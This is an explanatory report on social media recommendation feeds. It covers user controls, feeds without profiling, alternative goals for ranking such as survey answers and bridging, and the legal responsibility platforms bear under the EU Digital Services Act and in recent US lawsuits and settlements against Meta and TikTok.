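| Facebook | October 2026 | Add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt |

These controls differ in how long a request lasts and how much of the service it affects. Instagram applies a change of topics across the whole app. It also labels some recommended posts with the interest behind them, such as "From Running", so users can see whether a request has had an effect. According to Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026), Facebook's later version also works with interests.

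On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, users can ask to see more or less of a topic by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo", or by reposting someone else's request. Each request lasts three days. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) gives the examples of wanting more posts during a live basketball game and fewer about a series one hasn't caught up on. Three days is about right for those, but someone who wanted to avoid videos about dieting would have to repeat the request about ten times a month, publicly each time. Threads added another tool, Your Algo, in June, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026).

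YouTube keeps the requested feed separate from the normal homepage and deletes the request after 30 days without use. But YouTube says that videos watched there join the user's ordinary history and may influence her main recommendations. If she asks for guided meditations during one bad week, her homepage could later recommend more of them. According to heise's *YouTube*, the feature also requires an active viewing history. It therefore excludes people who have switched off their history to avoid being profiled.

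X released its custom timelines to paying users, according to MacRumors' *X Rolls Out AI-Powered Custom Timelines for Premium Users* (2026). iGeeksBlog's *This new X feature lets Grok AI control your feed* reports that Grok chooses posts using engagement patterns, not keywords alone, so other people's behaviour still helps decide which posts appear on the subject the user describes. Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) shows a prototype from June that would put a text box at the top of the main timeline.

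Services may also simplify the requests people write. *The prompt-driven feed leaves the labs* (2026), by 1492.vision, a company that sells publishers data about Discover, describes how Google turns each request into instructions to show more or less of something. This works well for "kitchen renovation" but is harder for "less anxiety-inducing news", because the same subject can be alarming in one article and reassuring in the next.

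In their announcements, Instagram, Threads and YouTube don't say how much weight a request gets against predicted engagement. Researchers could find out by copying accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and making a request from only some of the copies. A writer at Social Media Today expects few people to use Instagram's controls because most just want to open the app and scroll. Some workshop participants hoped that language models would make controls more popular, but others doubted that people who ignore a button would write a full sentence.

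### Switching off profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means, roughly, using software to evaluate a person's interests, behaviour or other characteristics from their data. The alternative doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the most popular videos in the country would probably qualify, since it doesn't depend on what any one viewer likes. The article also doesn't require platforms to make the alternative the default.

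Facebook and Instagram both already offered a feed without profiling when Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court. The group complained that users struggled to find the option and that the apps went back to the profiled feed when users closed them or moved to another section. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to remember each user's choice, or pay a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta appealed, saying that the European Commission, not national courts, should deal with such questions.

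Whether the control works depends largely on whether the app saves the user's choice, which is the point in dispute. If it doesn't, someone who opens Instagram eight times a day would have to switch off profiling about 240 times a month. The company would also benefit whenever she was too tired or hurried to do so.

A feed without profiling also has drawbacks. Chronological feeds showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources in 2020, and they still include posts from any accounts that a user found through the algorithm.

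### Using someone else's ranking

Users of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, can choose among feeds that other people have built. Each feed is a program on its builder's server. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky requests a list of posts from that server and displays them in the order given. One feed might show every post about pottery, newest first, while another favours friends who seldom post. A user who dislikes a feed can switch to another without losing her contacts, so the builder can't rely on the difficulty of leaving, which keeps people on platforms.

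Building a feed takes some technical skill. Carroll and colleagues cite Malki and others, who use language models to build Bluesky feeds and who recommend letting people adjust a feed while they read it instead of setting it up separately.

In 2020 a Stanford University group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed something similar for dominant platforms. Users could choose independent services, which the group called middleware, to rank or label a platform's posts for them. A newspaper, a church or a trade union could offer one, and no single company would decide what everyone sees.

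Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension, a simple form of middleware, to move hostile posts lower in users' feeds on X. An extension can only rearrange the posts that the platform sends. If X sends 100 posts and two are about pottery, the extension can move those two to the top but can't add a third.

A service that chose from all available posts would need much more access, which raises a privacy problem. Nora can agree to share her own clicks with a new ranking service, but her friends haven't agreed to share the posts they wrote only for her. Middleware also makes it easier to leave a bad ranking, but it doesn't ensure that a better one is available. The new service would have to pay for its computers, and if it relied on advertising, it would have the same reason as the platform to hold her attention.

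### Users who coordinate their signals

With collaborative filtering, people can also try to change one another's feeds. For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw. Some readers on TikTok, for example, have organised to boost authors from marginalised groups whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

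The researchers analyse when this can work. A recommender that has limited data and summarises tastes with a few numbers keeps only the strongest patterns. Suppose 90 people like a popular book and 10 others like a niche one. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the number of fans, which is about 9.5 for the popular book and 3.2 for the niche one. If the system drops patterns weaker than 4, it retains nothing about the niche readers' preference and recommends the popular book to them too.

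Now suppose 20 fans of the popular book also interact with the niche one, at 0.8 times the level of a real fan. The second pattern's strength rises to 4.4, so the system keeps it and the niche readers get the book they want. The 20 helpers still get the popular book, because their signal for it is stronger. They need to interact with the niche book enough for the system to keep the second pattern, but not more than with their own favourite, or the system would treat them as niche readers.

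Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy barely changed. However, the campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than a real campaign would probably recruit.

The researchers point out that a protest like this can benefit the platform by improving recommendations and increasing engagement. But people with worse aims can use the same methods. Workshop participants said that users often report or block posts strategically so that fewer people see them. Platforms respond by capping the effect of such signals or giving users trust scores. A cap that stops a group from burying a rival's posts could also stop readers from promoting a neglected author, since both look like a sudden burst of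 coordinated activity.

### Burden, narrowness and the default

Controls can shift work from the company to its users. A button like "Not interested" helps only after an unwanted video has appeared, and Mozilla recommended tools that let people shape their recommendations in advance. The work can be light, as in the TikTok trial on cooking videos, where the accounts that used the button pressed it only about ten times in 200 videos. That is reasonable to ask of someone who is bored with recipes, but much less reasonable to ask of a depressed 14-year-old, who would have to recognise each harmful video as harmful and then look for a hidden menu. Controls are therefore a better remedy for videos that don't match a user's tastes than for dangerous content.

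Another worry is that people will use controls to filter out views they disagree with. Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter timeline based on stated preferences, and it contained fewer posts from political opponents. But written requests don't have to narrow a feed. In the Letterboxd study, such requests led people to films they hadn't seen, and 1492.vision says that requests on Discover mostly bring up content that had almost never circulated there. Neither example is about politics, where the worry is greatest. A language-based control lets people ask for civil posts from the other side, but it is unclear how many would.

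Low uptake also limits what controls can achieve. If 3% of users use a control that removes 88% of the posts they don't want, and everyone starts with the same number of unwanted posts, the total falls by 2.6%. A change to the default ranking that removed 5% of everyone's unwanted posts would remove almost twice as many. This comparison understates the effect of controls a little, because the people who use them probably have more unwanted posts to remove.

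A company can also use the few clicks its controls get to improve the default ranking. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post, and used it to predict what other people would dislike. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%, and scores on a survey asking whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. This helped people who had never used a control, but only because Facebook chose to use the clicks that way.

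A platform could also have no default for some choices. After a new user's first week, it could show her a profiled feed and a chronological one side by side and ask her to pick, with neither preselected. That would take her a minute, and her answer would be better evidence of what she wants than her not opening a settings menu.

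## Ranking for goals other than engagement

Few people use controls, so a platform that relies on them learns mostly about an unusual minority. It can get a more representative picture from item-level surveys, in which it asks randomly chosen users about a particular post or video. Typical questions are whether the post was worth the user's time and whether she wants to see more like it.

### Ranking by survey answers

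A platform can ask about only a tiny share of what it shows, so it has to predict the rest of the answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for Reels, Facebook's short videos:

1. Each day, Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video the user has just seen matches her interests, from 1 to 5.
2. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no, and weight them to correct for the kinds of people who tend not to reply.
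3. A small model learns to predict the answer. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of actions such as likes, so it doesn't have to learn everything from a few thousand replies a day.
4. The predicted answer goes into the value function, which moves promising videos up a little and poor matches down.

Facebook had previously guessed people's interests with a rule based on their behaviour. Users agreed with 48% of the matches identified by the rule and 63% of those identified by the new model. The model also found 66% of the videos that matched users' interests, compared with 45% for the rule. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

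The ratings in that test came from the same question Facebook had used to train the model. The result shows that Facebook can get better answers to this question, but not that people were glad they watched. A video about a man's favourite football team may match his interests perfectly and still keep him up too late.

Predictions of survey answers are also imprecise. At the industry workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up, one platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. If users find half of all posts worthwhile, and a model with that correlation splits the posts into a higher-rated half and a lower-rated half, users would find 60% of the higher-rated half worthwhile and 40% of the lower-rated half. Someone who reads 40 posts a day, all from the higher-rated half, would get 24 worthwhile posts instead of 20. That is a useful gain across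 a whole feed, but the prediction for any single post is unreliable. Several platforms also said that the same model could work well for posts about cats and badly for posts about politics.

The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often seen large differences between answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and answers to whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

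Even rough predictions can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The effect on retention is less clear. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but the workshop's organisers knew of no clear public evidence. Meta has since reported better retention from the Reels model, and a barely measurable gain from asking people whether they expected to return.

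Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using predicted survey answers. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes the practice as "far from pervasive" across the wider industry. Surveys take more work than logging clicks, the answers are noisy, and frequent questions annoy people. Many companies therefore use surveys to track users' general sentiment but not for ranking.

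### Approval across divided groups

A post can do well in surveys, as well as in likes, because one group loves it and another can't stand it. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that people on opposing sides both approve of. Suppose 100 people on the left and 100 on the right see three posts:

| Post | Approve on the left | Approve on the right | Total | Product of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
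| Insult aimed at a right-wing politician | 90 | 5 | 95 | 0.045 |
| Accurate report that embarrasses the right | 80 | 12 | 92 | 0.096 |
| Advice on claiming flood relief | 45 | 40 | 85 | 0.180 |

Ranking by total approval puts the insult first and the flood advice last. Multiplying the two sides' approval shares reverses the order, because a post needs support from both sides to get a high product.

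X's Community Notes, which add users' corrections to posts, work on a similar principle. The system infers the main division among raters from their ratings of notes, without needing data on their party, and favours notes with support on both sides. Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that people rated such notes as more helpful. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that content that engaged a politically mixed audience was of much higher quality.

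The accurate report in the table scores about half as much as the flood advice only because one side dislikes its content. This is a weakness of the method, since a ranking that favours agreement may not favour accuracy.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* compared several ways of ranking posts. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short argumentative posts. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on the same six topics before and after reading a feed of three posts. Bridging-based ranking brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. A ranking that selected posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate did so. Ranking posts by their popularity with the reader's own side left people more polarised and less accurate than any other ranking, yet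 readers rated those posts as more insightful. A survey that asked whether posts were "insightful" could therefore have favoured the feed with the worst results. The feeds were very small, though, and the researchers measured people's views straight afterwards.

### Six months of prosocial ranking

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested such ideas on real feeds for much longer. The researchers chose three rankings through a competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied them to American users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while a comparison group kept ordinary feeds. The study included 9,386 users in total. The main outcome was an index of partisan hostility, which combined people's feelings towards each party with how comfortable they were being friends with supporters of the other party.

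| Change to the feed | Effect on partisan hostility |
|---|---|
| Raise posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not statistically significant |
| The same, and lower insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Add posts that challenge stereotypes of each party | Not statistically significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would value | Not statistically significant |
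| Add news from credible and politically varied sources | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates were in the direction of less hostility, and the average effect was 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

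The fourth row is the closest to ranking by cross-group approval, but the approval was simulated. A language model predicted whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would both find a post valuable. The weak result may therefore be due as much to inaccurate predictions as to a flaw in the principle.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news and stereotype-challenging posts. The researchers suggest that people may dislike bad news and unwelcome surprises, or that the new posts may have pushed out ones they valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced hostility without significantly worsening participants' experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

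The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might have a larger effect. Creators might also respond to the change by posting differently. But only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and people willing to keep a researcher's extension installed may not be typical.

### When the best recommendation is nothing

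Surveys and bridging-based ranking are ways to evaluate the posts a platform shows. Anwar and colleagues propose a recommender that also accounts for what the user would do if she closed the app. As in the language app example, she picks the option with the highest weighted average of enrichment (what she really wants) and temptation (immediate appeal). The recommender tries to maximise the enrichment of whatever she ends up doing, on or off the platform.

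Suppose she weights enrichment and temptation equally, and spends some evenings gambling online and others revising for an exam. Gambling has an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 10, which average 5. Revision has 9 and 2, which average 5.5. The service can offer a lecture (7 and 2), a popular science show (6 and 6) or cat videos (3 and 10).

| What the service recommends | Enrichment if she would otherwise gamble | Enrichment if she would otherwise revise |
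|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 |
| The lecture | 0 | 9 |
| The science show | 6 | 6 |
| The science show and cat videos | 3 | 3 |

The lecture is the most enriching video, but recommending it achieves nothing because she never picks it. The science show keeps her from gambling on some evenings and from revising on others. If the service doesn't know whether she would otherwise gamble or revise that evening, the show has a value of 6, and an empty screen has an expected value of 9 multiplied by the probability that she would revise. The empty screen is therefore better if she would revise on more than two-thirds of evenings.

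The last row shows that adding a recommendation can do harm. In an ordinary model a user can ignore an extra video, but here she gives in to the cat videos, which halves her enrichment. This also makes exploration riskier, because a varied list is more likely to contain something she can't resist.

To use this method, a service has to separate enrichment from temptation. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing ratings with choices, assuming that people think more about enrichment when they rate a video than when they pick one. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 75% in ratings and 25% in choices, and temptation has the remaining weight in each. A video that scores 8 by a user's choices and 4 by her ratings must then have an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10. A real service would also have to estimate the weights and ask people how worthwhile their time off the platform is. The dating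 app Hinge already asks something similar when it surveys users about how their dates went.

In simulations with 1,000 users, this recommender produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It also did best in a simulation based on real film ratings, but that simulation used the researchers' own model, fitted to those ratings, as the ground truth. The method suits services where people choose a film or a long video. It suits social feeds less well because people have usually taken in a post before they can decide whether to read it.

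### Learning when to suggest a break

A service could also keep recommending videos but sometimes suggest a break instead, as in the system by Saig and Rosenfeld. To learn when a break would help, it uses equations that ecologists developed for predators and prey:

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \lambda\left[\beta z(1-p) - \alpha\right] \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = z\left[\gamma(1-z) - \delta\lambda(1-p)\right]$$

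Here λ is how often the user asks the app for something to watch, *z* is her level of interest, and *p* is the share of requests that the app answers with a break. Good recommendations bring her back with strength β, and her habit fades at rate α. Watching uses up her interest at a rate set by δ, and her interest recovers over time at a rate set by γ. Heavy use exhausts the interest it depends on, much as predators can deplete their prey.

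Suppose β is four times α, and γ/δ is 40 requests a week. Without breaks, she settles at 30 requests a week, with her interest at a quarter of its maximum. If the app answers half her requests with a break, her interest settles at half its maximum and she makes 40 requests a week. She gets a video for only 20 of them, so she opens the app more often but watches fewer videos. When β is less than twice α, breaks only reduce her requests.

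The system counts all 40 requests as engagement. A company that earns money from each video shown might prefer the version without breaks. The tests used simulated behaviour, so they don't show whether real users would follow the suggestions or come back refreshed.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign urging people to rest, run by one of China's biggest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. The company asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022.

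The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 am and 5 am, it added a small bonus to the reminder videos' scores for these users, which made a reminder more likely to appear in their feeds. The bonus stopped once a user had received a reminder. The campaign therefore changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app shows an average user each day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 am and 5 am, and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, so these averages include many people who never received one. The researchers estimate that among people who received a reminder because of the bonus, late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%.

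Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for about six weeks, though several of those weekly increases could be due to chance.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders retrained the recommender. If a system wrongly predicts that someone has little interest in celebrities, it seldom shows her celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence that the prediction is wrong. A music service that stops playing a song after a few unlucky reactions has the same problem. The bonus made the system show people a celebrity video, and their reactions gave it new data.

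Their formal model adds a threshold, because platforms don't change a recommendation policy after every small signal. Suppose a user's ideal share of celebrity content is 0.9, the system's estimate is 0.5, and the system changes its policy only if the estimate moves by more than 0.1. Ordinary data might move the estimate by 0.08, so the policy stays the same. If the campaign's data move it by 0.2, the system adopts 0.7 and keeps it after the campaign ends.

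In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group and anime a 2.5% larger share, while the share for books was 2.4% smaller and for cars 1.8% smaller. The categories that gained most were generally those that celebrity fans already tended to see. People also became more likely to watch what the app showed them in almost every category. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same. This suggests that the celebrities hadn't simply made people fonder of the app.

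The increase in use is well established because the platform assigned people at random. The explanation is less certain because the researchers inferred the retraining from the feeds and did not observe it. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. The app uses the time of day when scoring videos, so more late-night viewing could itself have shifted the mix towards games and anime.

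Luo and colleagues conclude that the feed became a better match for people's tastes. In their model, this means that the mix of videos is closer to the mix a user prefers, which they assume makes her watch more. They didn't measure sleep, regret or satisfaction, and they leave the effect on welfare open. A man who discovers a comedian he loves at three in the morning has a better-matched feed, but he loses sleep to watch it. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the recommender became better at choosing videos, but its ranking didn't account for whether he should be watching any. A night-shift worker might have gained from the same change.

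The reminders may have worked for some people. Among users who hadn't opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though this too could be chance. A platform could try to keep that benefit by leaving reactions to reminders out of its training data, or by showing them as messages outside the feed. It would also need to follow users for months, because a one-week test can't show what the recommender has learned.

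### Who chooses the goal, and what it costs

A company that surveys its users still chooses the ranking goal, because it writes the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms try different wordings until they find one whose answers match the quality measures they already use. They can then use an innocuous question to justify a more controversial decision to rank certain posts lower. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

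Someone has to decide which divisions matter in bridging-based ranking, and which of a person's desires the enrichment recommender should serve. Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one built for engagement. They expect people to choose theirs, because people who consider the choice carefully want to reach their goals. The choice of goal would then be the user's own, provided she could change it later. Jason Burton, who led the experiment described by the University of Copenhagen, thinks regulation may be necessary because platforms may reject rankings that threaten their business.

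How much engagement a company loses depends on the goal and the platform. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The exception was the ranking meant to appeal to both parties, which reduced time on X. The earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, also reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changed the number of hostile posts without significantly affecting how often people reposted or liked. So a company can sometimes pursue a social goal while losing little or no engagement, which suggests that its existing ranking wasn't the best available even for its own purposes.

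Writing in Lawfare, people who have long worked in and studied large platforms reject the idea that companies care only about engagement. They argue that a company has to look after its platform's broader health if it wants the platform to last. But the employees who run a feed may have narrower incentives. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie performance reviews and bonuses to engagement, and that most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than three months. A team may never get credit for a change that lowers viewing this month but raises retention next year.

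Companies have the least reason to adopt ranking goals that reduce use. Meta's survey model raised engagement, so Meta could adopt it without giving anything up. But when a recommender sends a student back to her revision, the company loses an evening's viewing, and she may not make up for it by watching more the next day.

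## Who is responsible for what the feed does

Companies have little commercial reason to choose a ranking that reduces use, so courts and regulators have begun to decide what companies owe their users. Suppose Maya, who is 15, falls out with her friends and lingers on a few videos about loneliness. The app shows her more, she watches those too, and within a week most of her feed is sad. Responsibility could lie with Maya, the people who made the videos, or the company that chose what the ranking optimises for.

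### Users, authors and the company

The case for holding Maya responsible is that the feed reflects what she did. If she had lingered on football videos, the app would have shown her more of them. In Amnesty International's 2023 audit, test accounts that also rewatched videos on other topics received far fewer videos about mental health. But people are usually responsible for a result only if they could have foreseen it and had a fair chance to avoid it. Maya may not know that the app treats a pause as a reason to show her more videos like the one she paused on, and she may never have found the "Not interested" button. Her feed also depends on what thousands of strangers watched after similar videos. An adult who understood all this and still looked for bleak videos every night would bear more of the responsibility.

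Someone who posts a video encouraging self-harm is responsible for that video, whoever recommends it. Most sad videos don't encourage self-harm. A man who talks about his divorce has done nothing wrong, and he can't know that his is the fortieth sad video Maya has seen that evening. If the harm comes from seeing forty of them, no single author could have prevented it.

The company decided that watching a video is a reason to show more like it. Nobody there chose sad videos for Maya, and the same rule works well for a girl who lingers on piano lessons. These facts defend the company well against a charge of malice, but less well against a charge of carelessness, which depends on what it should have known and done.

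| | What they chose | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | To keep watching | That sad videos keep coming, but perhaps not why | Her own viewing |
| An author | To post one video | What that video contains | That one video |
| The company | To treat watching as interest | How often one subject fills teenagers' feeds | The rule for everyone |

Holding the company responsible doesn't excuse an author who promotes self-harm. But only the company can both see and stop the build-up of ordinary sad videos in a user's feed, so the best case against the company concerns that build-up rather than any single video.

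### The European duty to reduce risk

The EU's Digital Services Act puts this kind of responsibility on the company. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and that Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The Act calls these risks systemic, because they arise from how a service works and can affect many people at once.

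The European Commission, which enforces these rules, therefore has to show only that the company didn't take enough care over a risk to people like Maya, not that the feed made her ill. This makes a big difference for self-harm and body-image content, since audits show that feeds can intensify it but no experiment has tested its effect on teenagers.

The Commission reached four preliminary findings under the Act in 2026.

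| Date | Platform | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| July | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | Rabbit holes |

The February case against TikTok covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (Moon, 2026) reports the July finding against Meta. The title's "illegal" is premature, because a preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer.

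The November case is the closest to Maya's. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the system treats repeated watching or liking "as positive signs of interest". The Commission is thus objecting partly to an assumption behind most recommenders, that behaviour shows what people want.

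*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. The Commission complains that TikTok didn't analyse them properly or set adequate safeguards. If so, TikTok would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen what happens to someone like Maya. Officials told journalists that the EU had never directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and one said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

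Holt (2026) reported in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* that the EU wants TikTok to change how the For You page works. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The claim about control moves some of the responsibility back to users, but its strength depends on how well the controls work. In the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, a rejected topic sometimes returned once an account began watching it again.

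TikTok can now examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A final decision would also matter to other platforms whose feeds treat watching the same way.

Dittmer, who campaigns on the subject for Amnesty International, thinks the process is too slow. It starts with risk reports that the platforms write themselves, and regulators must then prove that a company fell short of standards the law never made clear. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they meet. These would include feeds based on what users expressly ask for and a ban on infinite scroll and autoplay. Clear rules would be easier to enforce, but they would also commit regulators to particular design changes before anyone has tested which ones help teenagers most.

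### How American plaintiffs sue over design

In the United States, plaintiffs first have to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If Maya's parents sued Instagram for showing her a video about suicide, Meta could reply that someone else had made it. Plaintiffs therefore try to base their claims on what the company did itself. A claim about design usually has three steps:

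1. The company chose a feature, such as autoplay or late-night notifications.
2. The feature harms young users whatever the posts contain.
3. The company could have made it safer without checking or removing anyone's posts.

This works well for lost sleep. If every video in Maya's feed were about cats, autoplay could still keep her up until two in the morning. It works less well for rabbit holes, because forty cat videos probably wouldn't make her sadder. The company wrote the ranking rule, but this harm depends on what the videos contain. Section 230 would therefore be more likely to block a lawsuit about Maya's sad feed than one about her lost sleep.

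A plaintiff can also accuse a company of misleading people. A promise that an app is safe for teenagers is the company's own statement, so Section 230 offers less protection. The 2023 lawsuit by a group of states combined both approaches, alleging that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to drive excessive use and lied to families about the risks.

### Verdicts and an order in 2026

Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent, Scientific American reported. A Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The penalty was $375 million, the legal maximum of $5,000 for each of about 75,000 violations.

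The New Mexico case then went to a second phase without a jury. On 6 August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the harm, including $420 million for treating young people. The blogger rawveg quotes the order at length in *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*. The judge found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. He rejected the Section 230 defence because the state was challenging "various platform designs and features, rather than third-party content".

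Yet paragraph 173 of the order grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The judge imposed some other product changes, which rawveg considers peripheral. A girl like Maya in New Mexico could get treatment paid for by Meta and then return to a feed ranked by the same formula.

The finding about harm is also about the platforms as a whole, including messages, notifications and contact with strangers, not just ranking. A civil court can reach such a finding by weighing testimony and internal documents, without an experiment that isolates the feed's effect.

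rawveg doubts that the payment will change what Meta's systems optimise. A bill for past harm gives a company little reason to change by itself, because Meta owes the $567 million whichever formula it uses next year. The order will affect the ranking only if Meta expects that keeping the present formula will lead to more such bills.

### The settlement with the states

That expectation is reasonable, given how many people are suing. In May 2026, Meta settled the first case due for trial over costs that schools attribute to social media (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). On 18 August, a trial of the states' lawsuit opened in Oakland, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first.

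The trial ended after just over a week. On 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury will decide those states' claims. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, and the deal's deadlines run from 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

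The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and an announcement by Meta (2026) set out the settlement's main terms. If Maya uses Instagram, these terms would affect her as follows.

| Term for under-18s | What changes for Maya |
|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent allows more | She sees fewer videos, ranked as before |
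| No access from midnight to 6 am, unless a parent allows it | She can't scroll late at night |
| Prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use | She gets a reminder that she can ignore |
| Option to turn off autoplay | She has to tap for the next video, if she or a parent chooses this |
| Option of a feed without personalisation | Her past viewing stops shaping her feed, if she or a parent chooses this |

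Only the last term deals with the ranking that filled her feed with sad videos, and the option it offers isn't the default. Meta has promised to remind teenagers about it from time to time. Fewer than 1% of people hid like counts when Meta let them, so the wording and timing of those reminders could matter more than having the option. "The settlement puts too much emphasis on parental controls," Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law says in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). She would have preferred changes to the default algorithms. The settlement also doesn't change infinite scroll.

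The time limit may not affect many teenagers. *Two Reasons Meta’s Settlement with State Attorneys General is a Win* (Sharma, 2026) cites a 2023 Gallup survey in which teenagers spent an average of 1.2 hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. But that average could include a large minority who spend three or four hours, and those are the teenagers a limit should reach. If TikTok and YouTube accept similar rules, the night block will grow to cover 10 pm to 7 am and the daily limit will fall to one hour. Meta describes this as one hour per app, so a teenager who used both Facebook and Instagram could still spend two hours a day on them.

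About $5 billion of the money also depends on Meta's rivals accepting such rules and making their own payments. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, which is a fair reason to want common rules. But the arrangement gives states a financial interest in spreading these rules, even if different ones would protect children better.

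An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies. It will have wide access to staff, systems and data, but its recommendations won't bind Meta. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

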